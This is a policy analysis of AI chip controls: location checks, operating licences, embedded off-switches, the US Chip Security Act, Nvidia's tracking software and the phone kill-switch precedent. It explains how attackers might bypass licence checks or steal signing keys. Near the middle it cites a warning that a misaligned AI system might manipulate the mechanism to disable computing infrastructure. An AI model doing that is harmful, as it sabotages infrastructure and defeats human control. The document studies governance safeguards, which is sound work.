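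CSET concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining them with physical inspections. That seems right, because inspectors can find out why a chip stopped replying, and the chip's signed replies make it harder to fool inspectors with fake stickers.

Location verification is the mechanism closest to being ready. Engineers have tried a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Avellar and Grunewald include it among the methods that could be in place in about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. This design doesn't require anyone to issue permissions, and a chip that fails the check keeps working. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the servers,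 while CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Operating licences

An operating licence is a cryptographic permission that a chip must renew to keep working at full capacity. O'Gara and colleagues call the idea "offline licensing". The chip doesn't need a constant connection, because its owner can receive the licence as a file and load it onto the chip.

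In a typical design, the issuer signs a licence for one specific chip that sets how long it may run or how much computing it may do. The chip checks the signature and tracks its use against that allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until somebody loads a new licence. The chip needs a tamper-resistant clock or meter to track its use. It also needs a counter that can only go up, so that nobody can load the same licence twice.

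Suppose licences last 90 days and a smuggler takes a chip abroad the day after a renewal. The chip will stop working within three months, even if nobody finds out where it went. Keeping it offline won't prevent this, whereas a phone in airplane mode can't receive a kill command. Staying offline doesn't defeat Activation Lock either, because a locked phone can't be set up without permission. But the phone needs permission only at setup, while a licensed chip would need it at every renewal.

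The issuer could also tie renewal to location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports would allow chips to be deactivated if they turn up in countries under export controls. They argue that this could make governments more willing to allow exports. If Washington feared that smugglers were moving chips to China through a third country, it might let Nvidia keep selling to that country instead of extending the controls to it.

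It is less clear who would issue the licences, and whoever held the key that signs them would have the real power. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments and AI developers might choose to set up licensing systems, perhaps under an international agreement, but only if the risks justified it. A chip company could also run one for commercial reasons. Nvidia's terms of service, for example, forbid customers to link cheap gaming chips for AI training, though some have done it anyway.

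Licensing is a research proposal and much further from use than location checks. The hardest unsolved problem is tampering. A chip's owner, possibly with a government's help, can open the chip, probe it and experiment for as long as the work is worth the money. O'Gara and colleagues say that more research is needed on robust protection against such attacks and on protecting the owner's private data.

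### Embedded off-switches

An embedded off-switch would spread many small licence checks across the chip, each controlling part of its computing, so that an attacker couldn't unlock the whole chip by breaking one check. James Petrie, a co-author of O'Gara's paper, described such a design in 2025.

Suppose a chip has 1,000 of these checking circuits, each controlling a thousandth of its capacity. An attacker who disables ten of them gets 1 percent of that capacity, and disabling most of them by hand might cost more than the chip is worth. The weakness is anything the circuits have in common. A design flaw that let an attacker bypass one would probably let them bypass all of them, and anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip without touching any hardware.

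Like other operating licences, the circuits stop the chip when permission lapses, without anyone pressing a button, and restart it when a valid licence arrives. The switch is soft in the sense that it can be reversed. A phone's owner can do this alone with a password, but a chip's owner depends on whoever holds the signing key to approve a new licence.

| | Location verification | Operating licence | Embedded off-switch |
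|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a diverted chip | It keeps working but may fail a check | It slows down or stops when its licence runs out | The same, with far more circuits to defeat |
| Who is in charge | Whoever runs the servers: the chip designer, BIS or an approved third party | Whoever signs licences: a government, a company or an international body | The same |
| Can it go on chips already sold? | On some, through a software or firmware update | Perhaps in a weaker form | No, it has to be part of the chip's circuits |
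| Readiness | Prototype tested, commercial software available | Research proposal | Research design |

### What the Chip Security Act asks for

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, Huizenga's co-lead was Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, and Arkansas Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

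As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) did not mention a kill switch, but it could have led to one. It would have given the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department would also have had a year to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and would then have had to require any it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reasonably interpreted "modify the functionality" as slowing chips down or adding a kill switch.

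The bill's immediate requirement was only to locate the chips, but some of the press went further. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that legislators had proposed trackers that would disable chips remotely if an adversary nation used them illegally. Reporters had made a similar mistake about Minnesota's phone law.

The sponsors ruled out the stronger reading in a redraft dated 15 July 2025, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025). They added a clause specifying that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. Huizenga kept the clause, with small changes, when he offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence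 bill in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Bill of May 2025 | House amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on each chip | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip went to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline after the Act becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| Do inspections or company attestations count? | Not mentioned | Yes |
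| Follow-up study | Includes ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Covers tamper prevention and any other suitable method |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct Commerce to require one |
| Changes to hardware | Allowed | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them for location checks |
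| Chips used in the United States | Not covered | Expressly excluded |

Supporters have overstated what the kill-switch clause does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause says only that the Act doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require one; it doesn't bar the department from doing so. Another clause in the June version preserves the department's other powers under export law. If those powers are broad enough, a future administration could try to demand a kill switch without relying on the Act. Still, a chip maker could comply with the Act without giving anyone the means to disable its chips.

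The June version also allows the department to waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met. Because it excludes chips in the United States, it would do nothing to halt a dangerous training run there. The Act is an anti-smuggling measure and doesn't address most of the reasons for using off-switches as a safety tool.

### From the committee to the defence bill

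The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite, and that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and he had nothing in writing and no public confirmation from Nvidia. But Nvidia had already built its own location software by then, which makes his account easy to believe.

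Others thought the bill had become too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, noted that the committee's version listed "periodic" inspections as an acceptable mechanism. Owners who can predict an inspection have time to move hardware beforehand, so she wanted random inspections. She also calculated that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. Both criticisms seem sound, and the replica servers in the Super Micro case support the first.

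By November 2026 senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Act, to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure added to it is much more likely to pass. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the three bills needed.

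A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but mentions no power to disable them. The tracking requirement is not law until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

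### Who proposes an actual off-switch?

The Act's political backers describe it as a way to find chips. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and says it doesn't want them either.

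O'Gara and colleagues discuss licensing and deactivation, and Petrie designed an off-switch, but in their joint paper they don't call on any government to require one now. They argue that new hardware takes years to develop, so researchers should prepare tools that governments and AI developers "can choose to use (or not use)" later. Other researchers propose detection without deactivation. Avellar and Grunewald want verification to lead to investigations and then to ordinary legal enforcement.

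The two camps aren't completely separate. One of O'Gara's co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation, the Action Fund, rejects kill switches in its defence of the Act. Someone can consistently study a tool and oppose a mandate for it, but the connection helps explain why a suspicious chip buyer might see location checks as a first step towards stronger controls.

### China's summons and Nvidia's location software

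On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for tracking features in exported chips. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against such features and against "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star.

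The regulator is not known to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The Chip Security Act can't have required one, because Congress had not passed it. The redraft disclaiming kill switches was already two weeks old, but a Chinese official could reasonably not have been reassured by it, since the original bill had called for a study of ways to alter chips, and a disclaimer in a draft doesn't bind later legislators.

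Nvidia responded within a week. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It also rejected the comparison with phones. Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese buyers, but it made the same argument to American policymakers, who wanted a different answer.

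Nvidia nevertheless built a way to locate its chips. In December 2025 it announced optional software for customers who run large numbers of them in data centres. The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, the same principle as the check described above. Nvidia planned to offer the software first on its Blackwell generation. It presented the software mainly as a tool for managing a fleet of chips and said it contained no kill switch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*.

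The free tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia described this as a way to help combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and combined communication delays with data on how the servers were running, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

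A smuggler's customer is unlikely to install Nvidia's tracking software. The tool will probably be most useful for helping honest cloud companies prove that their chips are where they should be, and for showing when chips have stopped reporting. US government auditors can use the results, Faisal reports. Nvidia could also refuse to sell more chips to a company that can't account for the ones it has, which would pressure the customer without requiring a kill switch in any chip.

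## Does the phone precedent support kill switches for AI chips?

Supporters of chip controls have cited the iPhone as a model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that AI chips should stop working unless the company that supplies them regularly authorises them. They call this "similar to a feature on iPhones" that disables a lost or stolen phone. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a related comparison in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). It describes the Secure Enclave, a security component in iPhones, as a good model for AI chips because it protects customers' privacy and helps deter theft.

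The phone precedent lends real support to kill switches for AI chips. Smugglers, like phone thieves, need buyers who can use the goods, and phone makers have shown that a company can put a lock on nearly every phone it sells. AI chips also already have many of the parts a kill switch needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can prove its configuration to an outside computer. The paper also mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires a licence for some of a processor's features.

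The evidence that phone locks reduce theft is harder to apply to chips, because chips are worth far more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. A thief can't afford to spend much on unlocking a $400 phone. But if smugglers spent $100 million on a way to bypass a chip lock, and it worked on all 140,000 chips, that would add only about $700 to the cost of each. CNAS warns that companies don't typically design commercial security hardware to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that their proposal would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

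### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia rejected the phone comparison in an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that "find my phone" and "remote wipe" were poor models for a chip kill switch because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It likened a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

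California's phone law undermines the "optional" and "software" parts of this reply. The lock is optional for the phone's owner, but manufacturers have to include it. California allows them to build it into the hardware, and it has to survive a factory reset. Nvidia's post chose the easy examples of finding and wiping a phone, which are ordinary software features. It doesn't mention Activation Lock, which is much closer to a kill switch.

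Nvidia's argument about user control is stronger. Under California law, only an authorized user, or someone that user has chosen, may turn off a phone's lock, and the user must be able to restore a recovered phone. The holder of a chip that depends on licences from Nvidia or the US government could do neither. Apple's customers rely on Apple to respect their control, because its servers perform the check, but the system normally does what the owner wants.

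Some phone buyers already agree to let a carrier or lender lock their phone remotely in return for getting it on credit. Trustonic, whose head testified to British MPs about phone theft, sells this locking technology to carriers and lenders, who can presumably use it when a customer stops paying. This may be a better precedent than California's law for disabling a chip that a buyer has resold illegally, because the lock enforces a condition of sale against the person holding the device.

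The Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, defends location checks by arguing that the chip's owner would control the software. It quotes Nvidia's line about user-controlled features in support, but leaves out the first word, "optional". That word matters because a smuggler would turn off an optional check. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a mechanism somebody can disable cannot verify that a chip isn't in an unauthorised place. Owners could perhaps be allowed to switch off the check if doing so triggered an inspection, but the check would then hardly be optional in Nvidia's sense.

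### Theft, diversion and government shutdowns

The same lock could serve very different purposes. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing system that would make stolen and smuggled chips useless. If somebody discovered that AI had dangerous capabilities, a regulator could also use the system to stop people from using chips they held lawfully, by not issuing new licences. The engineering is almost the same for both uses, so the important differences are who makes the decision and whom it restrains.

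The phone precedent applies almost unchanged if thieves steal a lorry carrying 500 chips to a data centre in Ohio. The company that bought the chips wants to disable them, benefits if the thieves can't sell them, and can unlock them if the police get them back.

Chip diversion differs from phone theft because the smuggler may own the chips. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. If the chips had been tied to a user account, as phones are, the shell company would have been the authorized user, and someone else would have had to overrule it to disable them.

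The phone precedent still gives some support to disabling diverted chips, since a lock would lower their resale value. But it gives buyers no reason to accept letting a foreign government switch off chips they have paid for. That argument has to come from export law. The cloud-level block that British police want is a closer parallel, because a list of reported phones would trigger it. Apple has not publicly committed to it.

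A government might also want to stop an owner who has broken no rule. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the example of an AI company discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make biological weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "controllable pause button" that governments or international bodies could use even on chips already in data centres.

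Phone laws don't support using kill switches to halt lawful AI work. California treated government use of the phone lock as a danger and made it subject to rules that normally require a judge's order. Any justification for halting lawful AI work has to be the danger of the work itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

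| | Stolen phone in California | Stolen chip | Diverted chip | Lawful owner's chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the command or withholds permission | The owner | The owner | The chip maker or a government | A government or international body |
| Whom it protects | The owner, and other owners if theft falls | The owner, and other owners if theft falls | The exporting country | The public |
| Who can decline the lock | The owner | The owner | Nobody who holds the chip | Nobody who holds the chip |
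| Who can undo a shutdown | The owner, with a password | The owner, with a key | Whoever issues licences | Whoever issues licences |
| Cost of a mistake | One person loses most uses of a phone for a while | The owner's computing stops until the owner unlocks it | An honest customer has to persuade a foreign authority to restore its computing | A company or a whole industry could stop work |

As control of the kill switch moves away from the chip's owner, the switch becomes less like a phone's, and mistakes become harder to correct and more expensive. For example, a cloud company that rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $480,000 for each day of a mistaken shutdown, not counting its customers' losses.

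The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if hospitals or critical infrastructure relied on the chips and had no backup. Nvidia lists MRI scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its processors. That list somewhat overstates the danger, because the Chip Security Act covers only AI chips for data centres, not consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But a hospital can also depend on software that runs in a data centre.

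### Could an attacker disable every chip?

Nvidia called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and objected that they create single points of failure. Petrie takes this danger seriously, and would protect the key that signs licences by requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing and by using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys are particularly important because the main design wires the matching public key into each chip's circuits, so the chips would apparently accept licences signed with a stolen key for as long as they remained in use.

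If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently, turning a soft kill switch into a hard one. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in different places.

A network failure could also stop licences from arriving. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and, in an emergency, sending new ones by satellite or carrying them in on a storage device. But longer-lasting licences would not help after a power cut, because in Petrie's design a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on. A data centre would need new licences before any of its chips could resume work.

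Apple's activation servers are also a central point of attack, but a phone needs them only during set-up, so phones already in use would keep working if the servers failed. The "Oleg Pliss" attacker apparently needed a separate password for each account, whereas one signing key could control a whole batch of chips. The good record of phone locks is therefore weak evidence that central licensing would be safe. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that a misaligned AI system might manipulate the mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, a danger with no equivalent in the phone debate.

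Opponents often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in it the next year, and only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Action Fund replies that location checks couldn't read anyone's data and would need no new hardware. That is a good answer for location checks. An operating licence wouldn't have to expose data either, but a government might well hold the key. In that respect, the failed Clipper chip is a closer phone precedent for licensing than Activation Lock.

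### Would foreign customers still trust American chips?

In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro, who wrote for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that even close allies would find it hard to accept an American power to disable their computers remotely. Castro asks Americans to imagine themselves as the customer. The Biden administration worried that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports.

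CSIS supports this with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying. Their reasons included rising costs, a wish for independence and fear of American control through the jet's software. But Kellerman points out in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the F-35 has no kill switch. Its buyers depend on the United States for software updates, maintenance and intelligence. So customers can lose trust in a product that has no kill switch. Leaving one out of AI chips would therefore not guarantee their trust, though including one would give them a stronger reason for suspicion.

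China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip shows how easily suspicion of a kill switch can arise. The Chinese regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The Action Fund's rejection of kill switches may not reassure Beijing, because Hendrycks, who runs its sister organisation, co-wrote the proposal for chips that disable themselves.

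The Action Fund replies that tracking would reduce the risk of smuggling and so let Washington allow more exports. This argument is persuasive for customers who otherwise couldn't buy the chips, and they might accept even a kill switch to get them. Customers who can already buy freely would gain nothing from tracking or a kill switch.

Foreign customers may also have few alternatives for now. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at between 70 and 95 percent, but notes that China is working on domestic replacements. If China succeeds, American control over AI chips will weaken, whatever Nvidia has built into its own. CSIS thinks chipmakers in Europe and Israel could benefit by presenting themselves as neutral. CSIS prefers voluntary checks that would give trustworthy customers easier access to American technology.

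People outside the United States kept buying iPhones that need permission from an American company's server, which is some evidence that foreign customers can accept a remote check. But Apple's server normally grants permission to anyone who has the owner's password, and buyers had little reason to think that the US government would use the server against them.

### Can several governments share the key?

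Kellerman mainly objects that tracking and disabling chips would give the United States enormous power. In wartime, for example, it could plausibly order companies to switch off chips abroad. Ansari likewise thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political rather than technical. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit this US power.

Anonymous location checks would make it harder to single out a customer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers chips that restrict themselves unless they can confirm that they are near a trusted server. A chip could contact the server without identifying itself, so the server's operator wouldn't know whose chips to ignore. But the operator could still cut off a whole region or refuse to answer anonymous chips.

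Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that chips could trust servers run by several states, so that no single state could disable chips by turning off its own servers. This would also make the system easier to cheat, because a participating state that wanted to help smugglers could secretly put one of its servers near their chips.

Governments could share control of operating licences too. Suppose *n* governments each hold a signing key, and a chip needs signatures from *k* of them. To stop a chip, enough governments must refuse that fewer than *k* are left to sign, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. To forge a licence, a thief must steal *k* keys. With five governments, the choices look like this:

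| Signatures a chip needs | Governments that must refuse in order to stop it | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two numbers in each row always add up to six, so anything that makes shutdowns harder to abuse also makes licences easier to forge. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report by Petrie and colleagues, suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so they would all have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead describes control by several parties as "akin to distributing a veto". The five-signature rule is the strictest form of this.

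The one-signature rule protects owners best, but it would not work for American export controls if China held a key, because China could license any chip smuggled to it. The five-signature rule would stop those chips, but it would also let any one government shut down everyone's chips. A rule that suits an international agreement on dangerous AI may therefore be useless against smuggling.

Another way to limit the key holders' power is to guarantee some uses of the chips even after a licence runs out. Petrie and colleagues propose a minimum set of permitted uses, which they liken to a "bill of rights". Chips could keep working in small groups, or on particular tasks that authorities had approved as safe, such as running a well-tested AI model. The permission would have to be irrevocable to be much of a safeguard, so nobody could reliably withdraw it if an approved model later turned out to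 be dangerous.

These arrangements are a long way from use. Ansari finds that researchers have proposed shared control of remote disabling only as a concept. No one has built a prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and it is unclear what should happen if one of them doesn't respond.

### Which of California's safeguards could carry over?

A chip law could easily copy California's rule that the lock must be reversible, because a new licence restarts the chip. That rule would forbid one option that Petrie and colleagues consider, in which a chip that detects tampering destroys itself by blowing microscopic fuses. The law could also set a deadline for restoring chips locked by mistake.

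California's kill-switch law lets a disabled phone still call 911. The nearest equivalent for a chip would be a minimum set of uses that remain permitted after it is disabled. These uses would be harder to define than an emergency call, because a hospital's essential computing may look much like any other work.

The requirement for a judge's order would be most useful when a government wanted to stop a lawful owner from using its chips. A judge could require evidence of immediate danger, limit the order to particular chips and give the owner a chance to challenge it. But while an agency has to act to cut off a phone's service, the issuer of a chip licence could stop the chip just by not renewing the licence. The requirement would therefore protect owners only if the law made the issuer renew every licence unless a judge had approved a refusal.

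Courts would also need a way to check that the issuer was obeying them. Petrie and colleagues note that a licence generally proves that it was issued, but that it is harder to prove that none was issued. Even a reliable American court might not reassure a customer in Malaysia, which would be asking a foreign judge to protect its computers from that judge's own government.

The right to opt out and the rule that only the authorized user may lift the lock could not carry over to diverted chips or government shutdowns. California can safely give phone owners these powers because it wants to restrain thieves. With a diverted chip, the owner and the smuggler may be the same company, which would decline the lock. A developer that a government wanted to stop would also decline it. These two safeguards gave phone owners control, so a chip law without them would lack the main thing that distinguished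 the phone lock from a government kill switch.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which proposes chip controls, recommends enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on people's personal communication devices.

### A theft lock for data-centre chips

Chip makers could follow the phone precedent more closely by offering data centres a lock that the owner controls. The owner would register its chips when they arrived, and each chip would need authorisation from the owner's server whenever it started up. After a theft, the owner would set the server to deny authorisation to the stolen chips. Nobody else would hold a key, and owners could leave the lock off.

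Owners already have some interest in tracking their chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its AI chips in its data centres to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its fleet software also keeps an inventory of a customer's chips. Neither system locks chips, but an owner could use similar records to decide which ones to disable.

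Such a lock would meet Nvidia's test, since it would be optional and under the user's control. It would lower the resale value of chips stolen from a warehouse or by an employee. If each owner had a separate key, an attacker who stole one key could not disable everyone's chips. But an owner who lost the key could be locked out of thousands of expensive chips, like the Samsung customers who locked themselves out of their phones.

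The lock could also help a little against smuggling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a "missing chips problem", in which a government hides chips and claims to have lost them. A company could make the same claim. If the chips had a theft lock, inspectors could ask the company to disable the missing ones. An honest owner would have little reason to refuse, but a dishonest one might agree and then secretly unlock them, so somebody else would have to control the unlocking of chips reported missing. That requirement would partly reopen the British dispute over who should control a block.

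The lock would not stop most smuggling. The shell company in Malaysia could have given its buyer the key, just as someone selling a used iPhone removes it from their account. The lock also would not affect Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, or stop a lawful owner from training a dangerous AI system.

Owner control could do more against diversion if untrusted customers rented computing instead of buying chips. *The Closing Window* recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and promoting cloud access, which would keep the chips in large data centres that governments can track. Customers would have no chips to smuggle, and the cloud company could cut off any who broke the rules. Ansari notes that cloud companies already suspend accounts without a kill switch in the chip. A suspended customer could still move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and the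 large cloud companies would gain much of the power that critics don't want governments to have.
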